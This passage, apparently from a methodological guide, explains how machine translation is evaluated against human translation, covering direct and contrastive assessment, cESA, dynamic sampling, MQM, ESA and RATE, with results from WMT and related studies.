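The BLEU scores would have led to a different conclusion. Raters ranked Google's service last, but it has the highest BLEU score against two of the three references. Its score of 46.97 against Reference-PE is expected because the translators had started from Google's output. The 33.56 against Reference-WMT may have a similar cause, since the team had noticed that people hired to produce references often use online translation, sometimes without correcting it. Against Reference-HT, the BLEU ranking is close to the raters' ranking, but all the scores lie between 17 and 21.

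The separate campaigns favour the system less than the combined table does.

| Campaign | Reference-HT, average score (z) | Combo-6, average score (z) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, round 1 | 68.6 (0.186) | 69.9 (0.256) |
| Sample 1, round 2 | 68.6 (0.233) | 68.6 (0.225) |
| Sample 1, round 3 | 68.5 (0.240) | 68.4 (0.229) |
| Sample 2 | 68.6 (0.212) | 67.9 (0.177) |
| Sample 3 | 67.4 (0.251) | 65.3 (0.147) |
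| Sample 4 | 66.6 (0.254) | 65.2 (0.179) |

Combo-6 had the higher z-score in only one of the six campaigns, and its narrow lead in the combined table comes from that campaign. The human translation was ahead on all three new samples, by 1.4 points on average. None of these differences was significant, so each campaign met the team's definition of parity. But three small differences in the same direction are weak evidence that the human translation was slightly better. The team did not combine the samples because it feared that different sentences would distort the z-scores.

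When Hassan and colleagues defined parity, they proposed a paired test, which compares the scores of two translations of the same sentence. But for the clusters they followed WMT and used a rank test that ignores the pairing. Differences in difficulty between sentences then add noise, which makes a small difference between entrants harder to detect.

The team limited its claim to this kind of text and this language pair. It also warned against comparing scores from different campaigns, because the quality of the other entrants affects how raters use the scale. The professional translation in this study averaged 68.5 and the human German–English translation at WMT 2023 averaged 89.9, but this difference does not show that the second translator was better.

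### What an average rating misses

A well-run DA measures how good the translations seemed, on average, to one group of raters answering one question about one set of texts. This is more direct evidence than any automatic score, but it is less informative about errors that are rare or hard to see.

A system can match human translators on average and still produce a few very bad translations. In 2019 the best English–Russian system at WMT tied with the human translation. Graham and colleagues took 540 of the segments and collected at least 15 ratings for each translation, because one rating is too noisy to judge a segment. They found 12 segments on which the system averaged below 50 and the human above 50, and none on which the human translator did very badly and the system succeeded. In one of the 12, a sentence about detained migrant children, the system translated "detained" as "delayed".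 Its translation averaged 2.1 points and the human one 64.8. For a news agency or a court, those 12 segments could matter more than the overall tie.

Raters also work fast. Those in the Microsoft study scored about 280 translations in two hours, not counting control items, which leaves less than 26 seconds to read each Chinese sentence, read the English and decide on a score. The team checked 500 sentences translated by Combo-6 and found missing words in 5.5 per cent and errors in names in 4.4 per cent. A rater working at this speed can easily give a high score to a fluent sentence that lacks a qualifying phrase or misspells an official's name.

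Results from WMT 2023 suggest that slower methods can change the result. In the English–German evaluation, DA+SQM did not separate the human translation from the five best systems, but experts who marked individual errors gave the human translation a lower penalty (2.96) than the best system, GPT-4 (3.72). The two groups of annotators worked on slightly different samples, so the method may not explain the whole difference. For Chinese to English, both methods placed the human translation well down the ranking. Still, Kocmi and colleagues warn that serious flaws in otherwise fluent output can get "hidden in the average" or escape notice.

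Even a patient rater cannot detect some errors from a single sentence. Chinese often leaves out the subject, so a sentence may say only that someone resigned in March. "He resigned in March" is a good translation of that sentence alone, but if the previous sentence introduced the person who resigned as a woman, it is wrong, and a rater who has not seen that sentence has no reason to deduct points.

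## How to run contrastive assessment

In contrastive assessment, raters see two or more translations of the same source text together and rank them, choose between them or score each one. Direct assessment instead has raters judge each translation against their own standard, which can shift over a long session.

A second translation can expose a mistake that a rater would otherwise miss. Suppose a German article reports that a bank is cutting its key rate "um einen Viertelpunkt" (by a quarter of a point). A hurried rater might accept "by four points", because the sentence is fluent and the German word begins with "vier" (four). If another translation shown alongside it has "by a quarter of a point", the rater will probably check the source.

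Unlike contrastive assessment, a "contrastive test set" is an automatic test without raters. Each item pairs a correct translation with a version that contains one deliberate error, such as a wrong pronoun, and a program checks whether a translation model gives the correct version a higher probability. WMT's *Shared Task: Metrics* describes a similar test of automatic metrics, which had to pick the better translation over a deliberately corrupted one. Because these tests measure whether a program recognises particular errors, not how good a system's own translations are, they cannot support a claim of parity.

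### Ranking and pairwise choice

Until 2016, WMT raters saw a source sentence, a reference translation and up to five system outputs, and ranked the outputs from best to worst. Ranking five outputs produces 10 pairwise comparisons, so the organisers collected comparisons quickly. Each screen showed only some of the systems, so from 2014 to 2016 the organisers combined the results with TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to rate Xbox Live players (Machine Translate, *Human evaluation metrics*). TrueSkill estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses, and gives more weight to wins against strong systems.

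The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) gives this growth as the reason WMT switched to direct assessment. WMT ran both ranking and direct assessment in 2016, and its slides, *Direct Assessment* (2016), report correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 for seven language pairs. The organisers estimated about 8 hours of ranking per system, compared with 2.5 hours for 500 direct assessments. The correlations were measured across systems ranging from weak to strong, so they do not show that the two methods would agree about a human translation and a system of nearly the same quality.

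A parity test needs only a few entrants, so comparing every pair is feasible. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) re-examined Microsoft's 2018 parity claim by showing raters a Chinese sentence with three English translations, one each from a human, Microsoft and Google. Raters ranked all three, with ties allowed. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, and the study collected 6,675 in total. In his 2020 study of WMT systems, Toral showed English–German and English–Russian raters only two translations, one by a human and one by the best system. He then used a sign test to check whether raters chose one side more often than chance would explain.

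In a pairwise choice, the evaluator shows raters the source text with two unlabelled translations, one human and one machine, in random left-right order, and asks which is better. Raters should also be able to answer "about the same". Without that option, those who see no difference have to guess, which pulls the result towards an even split. The evaluator should publish the number of ties, because the percentage of wins can be calculated without them. A system that wins 60 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 400 wins 60 per cent of its decided comparisons, the same as a system that wins 300, loses 200 and never ties, even though raters saw a difference every time with the second system.

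Contrastive assessment, like direct assessment, needs separate questions for adequacy and fluency. In *On Systematic Style Differences between Unsupervised and Supervised MT* (2021), professional translators compared two systems once for adequacy and once for fluency, rating each translation on a 6-point scale. They saw the source sentence only when judging adequacy, so a mistranslation could not lower the fluency rating.

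The same procedure works for longer texts. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (2021), raters saw a source document with two translations and chose the better one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. An evaluator who does this should count each document once in the significance test, because three judgments of one document give little evidence of how the system would do on others.

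### Scoring translations side by side

Raters can measure how far apart two translations are by giving every translation on the screen its own score. Novikova and colleagues proposed such a method, RankME, in 2018 for evaluating programs that turn structured data into sentences. In a competition between such programs, crowd workers saw five outputs for the same data and scored each on a continuous scale. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 2,979 of these five-way judgments for quality and 4,239 for naturalness, which workers judged without seeing the data. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), RankME gave significantly more consistent ratings than other methods. Sakaguchi and Van Durme's related method, EASL, described in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018), updates its estimates after each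 round of scores and uses them to select which items to show together next.

For translation, the corresponding method is contrastive DA. Raters see the source text and two translations, and score each translation on its own slider from 0 to 100. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) describes Microsoft's regular evaluations between 2018 and early 2021, which used ordinary source-based DA to compare two to four systems on about 500 sentences. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) used contrastive DA to compare GPT models with the best WMT systems. Five professional translators per language pair scored 425 pairs of translations, using the slider with labelled points that WMT had introduced in 2022.

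Those 425 pairs excluded identical translations. This saves work, but the average difference then applies only to sentences where the human and machine translations differ. To get the average for the whole test set, the evaluator should add the identical pairs back as differences of zero. For example, if the human translations score 2 points higher on average where the two differ, and a fifth of all the sentences have identical translations, the lead over the whole test set is 1.6 points.

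WMT tried contrastive DA in 2021 for English into Czech, German and Chinese. In the main evaluation, raters scored one system's translation at a time and saw the whole document. The organisers then took the ten best systems and two human translations for each language pair and had Microsoft's paid bilingual raters score them in pairs, as isolated sentences. The table shows each human translation's range of ranks among the 12.

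| Language pair | Human translation | One at a time, with document | In pairs, isolated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | A | 1 | 4–7 |
| English–Czech | B | 2–4 | 3–6 |
| English–German | A | 3–11 | 10–12 |
| English–German | C | 1–11 | 4–11 |
| English–Chinese | A | 1–5 | 6–11 |
| English–Chinese | B | 1–5 | 12 |

The contrastive ratings separated the entrants better in two of the three language pairs. For German and Chinese, the main evaluation had put all 12 entrants in one cluster. The contrastive ratings produced two clusters for German and three for Chinese, with about a third fewer ratings per entrant for Chinese. For Czech, the number of clusters fell from five to four.

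In all three language pairs, both human translations scored significantly below the top cluster of systems. The organisers attributed this to the missing context, since a sentence written for a particular document may seem odd on its own. But they had removed the context and introduced side-by-side viewing at the same time, so the results cannot show how much of the drop came from side-by-side viewing. An evaluator who wants the benefit of side-by-side viewing should keep the document on the screen.

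### Why joint viewing can make a comparison more precise

A parity test measures a difference between two scores. If A is the score of the human translation of a segment and B the score of the system's translation, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when both scores tend to be high on the same segments and low on the same segments. If both have the standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Over n segments, the standard error of the average difference is therefore

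SE = σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

The numbers in the next table are illustrative. They assume a standard deviation of 25 points and 500 segments.

| Correlation | Standard error | Smallest significant gap | Segments needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 3.1 | 1,250 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 2.6 | 875 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 500 |

The standard deviation is realistic. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, found one of 29.4 points for crowd workers at WMT 2021 and about 26 for professionals in another study. They also analysed 4,004 comparisons between systems at Microsoft, with about 600 judgments per system. In the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, the median difference between two systems ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 points. Lowering the threshold from 3.1 to 2.0 points would therefore make some undetected differences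 significant, though many would remain too small.

Scores for two translations of the same segment are partly correlated even when raters don't see the translations together. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) models a score as the sum of system quality, segment difficulty and random noise. Subtracting one translation's score from the other's cancels out the difficulty of the segment they share. Hassan and colleagues (2018) already had this advantage because their raters scored every sampled segment for all the systems, one translation at a time. If the same person rates both translations, that person's strictness cancels out too.

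Joint viewing can add to this because the rater reads the source once, settles on one interpretation and applies it to both translations. For example, a rater who objects to the usual English equivalent of a job title will deduct the same amount from every translation on the screen that uses it. If the rater had seen the two translations an hour apart, they might have deducted points from only one.

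The evaluator gets this precision only from a paired analysis, which uses the score difference on each segment, not from WMT's rank-sum test. Viewing the translations together can also reduce precision, because raters may use the sliders to stress which one they prefer and push the scores apart. If this lowers the correlation to −0.2, the standard error in the example rises to 1.73, higher than with uncorrelated scores.

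### Marking errors side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested joint viewing with professional translators who regularly use MQM, the method in which experts mark each error with a category and a severity. The translators worked in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations without marking errors. For the last, they had five options, from "much better" for one translation to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle.

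The texts were news from WMT 2023, with 377 segments from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. For each document, the same three people rated every translation in all three ways. For each language pair, Song and colleagues chose five pairs of entrants that an automatic metric could not separate, since close pairs are the hardest to judge. One English–German pair was the human translation and GPT-4.

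Raters who saw translations side by side treated shared errors more consistently. When two English to German translations contained the same error, raters marked the same words in both 45 per cent of the time when they worked on one translation at a time, and 79 per cent of the time when they saw the two side by side. For Chinese to English, the figure rose from 27 to 68 per cent. Consistency also rose, though less, for translations that had not appeared together. In Chinese to English, raters marked a larger number of serious errors of meaning when they worked side by side, and a check of 50 segments from one system found many that they had missed when working on one translation at a time.

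The next table gives the results for English to German, except for agreement and ties, which cover all five pairs. Agreement is Krippendorff's α, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. A lower score means a better translation, and the ranking scores are on a different scale from the two MQM scores.

| Method | Agreement | Ties | Human | GPT-4 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
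| MQM, one at a time | 0.23 | 6.9% | −0.35 | −0.27 | 0.037 |
| MQM, side by side | 0.36 | 11.5% | −0.32 | −0.31 | 0.412 |
| Ranking, side by side | 0.24 | 16.2% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.027 |

The human translation has the better average in every row, but an evaluator who had used only side-by-side MQM would have found no significant difference and could have declared parity. The other two methods, MQM and ranking, favour the human translation at the 5 per cent level, but that result depends on the test. The p-values appear to be one-sided, because elsewhere in the study two almost equal averages, 0.43 and 0.44, have a p-value of 0.448. A two-sided test would roughly double the values, to about 0.07 for MQM and 0.05 for ranking.

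Side-by-side ranking cost about a third less than ordinary MQM, by the team's estimate. It showed significant differences in two Chinese–English system pairs that ordinary MQM did not separate. It reversed the order of the systems in one English–German pair, but 37 per cent of the judgments were ties and the difference was not significant.

The gains in agreement are modest, especially from Chinese to English, where α rose from 0.22 to 0.25 with side-by-side MQM. The one-at-a-time ratings date from 2023 and the side-by-side ratings from 2024, so the raters' additional experience may explain part of the improvement. Consistent ratings can also be wrong, since a rater who objects to a correct term may now mark it in both translations.

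### The cESA protocol

Contrastive Error Span Annotation (cESA) extends joint viewing to more than two translations. It builds on ESA, in which raters mark errors by severity and then give a score. Zouhar and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The rater completes a short tutorial and then opens a screen with a source document and several unlabelled translations in parallel columns.
2. The rater marks each error as minor or major. Awkward phrasing is minor, and anything that misrepresents the source is major. A special tag stands for missing text.
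3. The rater scores each segment of each translation from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, using written descriptions of five levels of quality.
4. The rater can return to earlier screens and change the marks or scores.

The team tested cESA on 97 English–Japanese segments in 38 documents from WMT 2025, with ten entrants, including a professional human translation. Professional translators rated each document with one, two, three or four translations on each screen. A rater saw all of a document's translations in the same arrangement, spread over several screens. Two of the translations appeared twice, to check whether raters scored them the same way both times. A second group of raters repeated the whole evaluation.

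| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between raters | Difference within a rater | Stability | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Each difference is the average gap, in points, between two scores for the same translation. Stability measures how closely the ranking from a random subset of the data matches the ranking from the full data, where 1 is a perfect match.

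The clearest gain from showing three translations per screen instead of one was that raters needed 31 per cent less time per segment, largely because they did not have to reread the source for each translation. Different raters' scores were also 3 points closer together. However, raters were slightly less consistent when they scored the same translation again, and stability barely changed. They also marked fewer errors, so part of the time saved may come from less thorough reading. Zouhar and colleagues recommend three translations per screen, and WMT (2026) adopted that number for its human evaluation.

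A smaller comparison suggests that the instructions also matter. With one translation per screen, cESA's written levels and tutorial reduced the difference between raters from 15.9 points under ordinary ESA to 13.4, although raters took about 11 per cent longer. An evaluator who still shows one translation at a time can adopt both without changing the layout.

The position of the human translation depended on the number of translations on the screen.

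| Translations per screen | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | CommandA-MT | Claude 4 | Human | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 5th |
| 2 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | joint 4th |
| 3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 3rd |
| 4 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 3rd |

Gemini and Algharb, a system from the WMT 2025 competition, scored above the human translation in every arrangement, and the other five systems always scored below it. The two systems' lead was smaller when three or four translations shared a screen. The better of the two was 4.9 points ahead with one translation per screen, 5.0 with two, 1.9 with three and 1.4 with four. With only 97 segments, the last two gaps are weak evidence that either system translated better than the human, and equally weak evidence that they translated just as well.

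The team also checked whether a translation's score depended on the others on the screen. Position on the screen made very little difference. A translation scored about 0.2 points lower on average when its neighbours used similar wording, and about 0.5 points lower when they were better. The second effect was larger in some calculations, reaching 1.4 points with three translations per screen when the team measured the neighbours by their average score. That is close to the 1.9 points that separated Gemini from the human translation. Random grouping spreads this penalty across the entrants. If a program always placed the human translation beside the two best systems, the penalty would fall mainly on the human translation.

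### Dynamic sampling

In large evaluations, many ratings go to systems that nobody expects to win. Dynamic sampling shifts ratings towards the leading systems while the evaluation is running. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues recommend first rating every system on a few segments, five in their simulations. The program then ranks the systems by their average scores so far and randomly picks the next one to rate, with each system's probability of being picked proportional to 1/rank. It updates the ranking as new scores arrive.

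With ten systems, the current leader receives about 34 per cent of the new ratings, the second 17 per cent and the last 3 per cent. If the ranking stayed the same, the leader would receive 1,024 of 3,000 ratings, the second system 512 and the last 102, whereas an even split would give each system 300. The last system's average would be less precise, but usually precise enough to show that it is far behind.

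The team simulated dynamic sampling with ratings from 37 WMT evaluations between 2023 and 2025. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.951 with the rankings from the full data, compared with 0.924 when every system received the same number of ratings. The correlation gave extra weight to the top of the ranking, where the method also collects the most ratings, so it is a poor measure of how well the method orders the weaker systems. WMT used dynamic sampling in its 2026 human evaluation. The organisers had planned to use it so that people could rate almost every submitted system, with weaker systems appearing less often as the work went on, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weak ones beforehand.

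In a parity test, the evaluator should reserve a fixed number of ratings for the human translation, since every comparison depends on it. Otherwise, if it scores badly on the first few segments by chance, the program will sample it less often. The reserved ratings should cover the same segments as the leading systems' ratings and be spread over the whole evaluation. As the program stops showing weak systems, raters see better translations on average and may become stricter, which would penalise any entrant they rate mostly towards the end.

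### Limits of a contrastive result

A preference does not show that either translation is good. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take two tablets every eight hours. One system writes "Take one tablet every eight hours" and another "Take two tablet each eight days". Raters may all prefer the first, but a pharmacist could not print either. Scores or error marks for each translation show that both are flawed. However, even the scores in cESA depend on the layout, since Gemini's translations averaged 80.4 alone and 85.4 in pairs. Evaluators should compare scores only within one arrangement, and publish how many translations they showed per screen and how they grouped them.

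Preferences can also form a circle. For example, raters might compare a human translation H with two systems, S and T. A third of the raters care most about accuracy and rank them H, S, T. Another third care most about style and rank them S, T, H, and the rest care most about terminology and rank them T, H, S. Two thirds of the raters then prefer H to S, two thirds prefer S to T, and two thirds prefer T to H. An evaluator who had tested only S against T and T against H would conclude that S beats the human translation, although most raters prefer the human translation to S. Methods such as TrueSkill, which give each entrant a single strength, cannot represent this. A claim of parity therefore needs a direct comparison between the system and the human translation.

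Even a direct comparison tests a system only against the human translations included in it. In WMT's 2021 trial for English to Chinese, all ten systems scored significantly higher than human translation B, while translation A shared a cluster with five of them. If the screen has room for three translations, an evaluator can show the system's output beside two independent human translations. If the two human translations differ from each other as much as the system's output differs from either, beating one of them is weak evidence about how the system compares with translators in general.

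## How to evaluate by marking errors

Raters who mark errors highlight the words they consider wrong, so an evaluator can check their judgments and see what kinds of mistakes each translator makes. Raters who only score a translation or choose between translations do not have to give a reason. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a program calculates the score from the marks, while in ESA (Error Span Annotation), raters choose the score themselves.

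### MQM step by step

Two EU projects developed MQM between 2012 and 2018 as a general list of error types from which users pick the ones they need. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for research on machine translation, and their version has become the standard one. It works as follows:

1. The rater reads the source document beside its translation, segment by segment.
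2. The rater highlights each error as precisely as possible. The highlighted words are the error span. If text is missing, the rater highlights the untranslated words in the source.
3. The rater chooses a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and usually a subcategory, such as mistranslation or omission.
4. The rater chooses a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor error is noticeable but does not mislead. "Neutral" is for personal preferences.
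5. A program adds up the weights, which are 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 0 for a neutral remark.

Raters mark at most five errors per segment. If a segment is too garbled to pick out individual errors, they mark all of it as a "non-translation", which scores 25. Segment scores therefore run from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

Suppose a German newspaper writes "Der Ausschuss lehnte den Vorschlag am Montagabend ab, weil die Kosten stark gestiegen waren" (The committee rejected the proposal on Monday evening because costs had risen sharply), and a system translates this as "The committee accepted the proposal on Monday, because the costs had strongly climbed". A rater might mark four errors in the translation.

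| Error span | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| abend (in the source) | Accuracy: omission | Minor | 1 |
| strongly climbed | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
| the comma | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The segment scores 7.1. A second rater, who overlooks the comma and the missing "evening", scores it 6. A third also overlooks the comma but considers the missing "evening" misleading and calls it major, which gives 11. The evaluator averages the three scores to get 8.0 for the segment, then averages over all segments to get the system's score.

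Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems.

### ESA: fewer decisions and a direct score

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) dropped the categories and had raters mark the errors in each segment, then score it from 0 to 100. In the tutorial, raters see translations of "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" (The dog ran outside). "The dog walked outside" has a minor error and should get 80, while "The dog stayed inside" has a major one and should get 20. Another example is correct but stilted, so raters should mark nothing and give it about 70.

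ESA ranks systems by this direct score because adding up errors can mislead. An MQM penalty grows with the length of the text, so two major errors in a paragraph add 10 points and four in a paragraph twice as long add 20, although the quality is the same. In a parity test, the human and the machine translate the same segments, so the length effect favours neither, but long segments influence the result more. One mistake can also require several marks, for example when a wrong German verb comes with the wrong auxiliary.

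The team compared the methods on 207 English–German segments from WMT 2023, translated by 12 systems and a human. ESA raters took a median of 34 seconds per segment, while the MQM raters, experts who earned twice as much per hour, took 49. Both methods ordered about 95 per cent of the pairs of entrants the same way as WMT's own MQM ratings.

The evidence on agreement is weaker. The scores of two ESA groups correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two MQM groups, but the MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. When raters repeated their work two months later, ESA was more consistent on one measure (0.40 against 0.19) and less consistent on another (0.15 against 0.21).

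ESA marks are also less complete. When the team inserted random words into translations, ESA raters marked the damage 56 per cent of the time and MQM raters 76 per cent. Even so, ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score in 86 per cent of cases. Evaluators can therefore rank translations by ESA score, but should be wary of counting errors from the marks.

### How expert raters changed the WMT 2020 ranking

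MQM became influential because it contradicted an existing ranking. Freitag and colleagues selected ten entrants for each of two WMT 2020 news test sets, which had 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Six professional translators per language pair marked errors with the whole document in view, with three translators rating each segment. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers scored the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6.

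The original WMT ratings were direct assessments. Researchers and translators compared the German translations with the source, while crowd workers compared the English translations with a reference. The next two tables give each score with its rank in brackets. Human-P is a human translation that linguists reworded as much as possible.

| English–German | WMT z-score | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM penalty |
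|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 0.569 (1) | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Human-A | 0.446 (4) | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| Human-P | 0.299 (10) | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Tohoku | 0.468 (3) | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| OPPO | 0.495 (2) | 5.03 (6) | 3.79 (5) | 2.25 (5) |
| eTranslation | 0.312 (9) | 5.02 (7) | 3.68 (7) | 2.33 (6) |
| Tencent | 0.386 (6) | 5.06 (4) | 3.77 (6) | 2.35 (7) |
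| Huoshan | 0.326 (7) | 5.00 (8) | 3.65 (8) | 2.45 (8) |
| Online-B | 0.416 (5) | 4.95 (9) | 3.60 (9) | 2.48 (9) |
| Online-A | 0.322 (8) | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

| Chinese–English | WMT z-score | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-A | not rated | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human-B | −0.029 (9) | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 0.102 (1) | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
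| WeChat | 0.077 (3) | 4.99 (8) | 4.02 (4) | 5.13 (4) |
| Tencent | 0.063 (4) | 5.04 (6) | 3.99 (5) | 5.19 (5) |
| OPPO | 0.051 (7) | 5.07 (4) | 3.99 (5) | 5.20 (6) |
| THUNLP | 0.028 (8) | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| DeepMind | 0.051 (6) | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) | 5.41 (8) |
| DiDi | 0.089 (2) | 4.91 (9) | 3.95 (9) | 5.48 (9) |
| Online-B | 0.060 (5) | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

In the WMT ratings, all eight Chinese–English systems beat Human-B, but with MQM both human translations beat all the systems, and the best system's penalty was 39 per cent higher than Human-B's. For English–German, Human-P rose from last place in the WMT ratings to third with MQM. The team concluded that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

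The professionals who only gave scores from 0 to 6 also ranked every human translation above every system, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. The change in ranking therefore came mainly from the raters' expertise, while MQM widened the gap and showed its causes. Most of the systems' penalty came from mistranslations. But the human translators added unsupported content more often than the systems in both language pairs, and left out more when translating from Chinese to English, perhaps because they gave up some accuracy to make the text read better.

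Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needed 951 ratings per entrant for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, with no more than three consecutive sentences from any document. Raters also differed in strictness. For Chinese to English, the most lenient rater gave an average penalty of 3.50 and the strictest gave 6.27, a difference larger than the gap between human and machine translations. This is another reason to have the same raters score every entrant.

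### What the first pass misses

Even experts often mark different errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared three independent rounds of MQM on the same WMT 2023 translations. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted two marks as matching if they shared at least one character. Agreement was 0.51 overall, 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, 0.19 for awkward style and 0 for register (level of formality). As a system approaches the quality of a human translator, the result depends more on minor errors, which raters mark less consistently.

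Part of the disagreement comes from oversights. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators revise finished annotations of WMT 2023 news translations. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and did not know whether the existing marks were their own, a colleague's or a program's. The table gives the changes as percentages of the number of existing marks.

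| Origin of the marks | Deleted, Chinese–English | Added, Chinese–English | Deleted, English–German | Added, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 10.9% | 30.1% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| Another rater | 25.3% | 59.2% | 20.9% | 54.6% |
| A program | 28.7% | 173.8% | 24.9% | 202.1% |

Raters revising their own work added three to four times as many marks as they deleted, so their mistakes in the first pass were mostly missed errors rather than false marks. Revision also improved agreement between raters. From English to German, two raters ranked a pair of translations in the same order 57 per cent of the time after one pass, and 66 per cent after both had revised existing marks. From Chinese to English, the figure rose from 53 to 57 per cent.

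A second pass by human raters adds to the cost. Having raters start from a program's marks adds no cost and also improved agreement, but raters may trust those marks too much. When the team planted false errors, raters left 13 per cent of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25 per cent in English-to-German ones, and one rater left 79 per cent. Riley and colleagues had no automatic marks for the human translation. In a parity test, the evaluator should provide automatic marks for both sides or neither, because raters who start with them tend to end up marking more errors.

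### RATE: separate scores for accuracy and fluency

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a study first published in November 2025, argue that MQM has too many categories and that both MQM and ESA favour accuracy over fluency. Their protocol, RATE, has three steps:

1. The rater marks each error and assigns it to one of ten categories or to "other". Four categories concern meaning: mistranslation, undertranslation (too vague), overtranslation (too specific) and omission. The other six are grammar, fluency, style, inconsistency, wrongly rendered names, and text that should have stayed untranslated.
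2. The rater gives the error a severity from 1 (debatable) to 5 (critical) and explains it in a comment.
3. The rater scores the segment twice from 0 to 100, once for accuracy and once for fluency.

ESA, by contrast, has no error categories, two severity levels and one overall score. The score's labels mostly describe how much of the meaning the translation keeps. RATE also adds up the severities of all errors in a segment to give an error total.

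The team tested RATE on 497 English–Russian segments from WMT 2024, covering news, literature, social media and speech. They evaluated the human reference and the seven top-rated systems, including one from Yandex, where most of the team work. Thirteen professional translators applied RATE after passing a translation test and an interview. A second group, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used ESA. The team also used WMT's own ESA ratings of the same segments for comparison.

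| Entrant | WMT ESA | Second group's ESA | RATE accuracy | RATE fluency | RATE average | RATE error total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 89.05 | 73.00 | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 | 12.15 |
| Dubformer | 90.49 | 76.01 | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 | 11.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | 88.49 | 75.53 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 | 12.56 |
| Unbabel Tower | 89.41 | 70.56 | 76.06 | 81.05 | 78.56 | 14.19 |
| Yandex | 86.80 | 70.60 | 73.87 | 82.82 | 78.34 | 13.97 |
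| GPT-4 | 85.67 | 69.99 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 76.47 | 15.87 |
| Online-G | 85.59 | 68.00 | 71.48 | 77.26 | 74.37 | 16.16 |
| Llama 3 | 78.23 | 63.24 | 71.36 | 68.98 | 70.17 | 19.55 |

WMT's ESA scores formed only two clusters on this sample, one of which contained seven of the eight entrants. The second group's ESA scores formed six clusters, and the RATE averages formed seven.

Two systems, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, scored above the human reference on accuracy, while the other five scored below it. On fluency, the human reference came first, 3 points ahead of Dubformer and more than 8 ahead of Claude. When accuracy and fluency errors were combined, the human reference, Dubformer and Claude shared the top cluster. These results therefore show systems surpassing humans on accuracy only for two systems, compared with one human translation in one language pair.

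The RATE raters took a median of 6.3 minutes per translated segment and marked 4.66 errors. The second group, which used ESA, took 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34. WMT's raters, who also used ESA, had marked only 0.65, and Popov and colleagues put the usual time for ESA at 34 seconds. The large difference between the two ESA groups suggests that raters and working time matter at least as much as the protocol. But the second group also saw all eight translations of a segment together and had extra examples of errors in Russian, so the causes are hard to separate. Popov and colleagues could not afford to have the same raters use every protocol.

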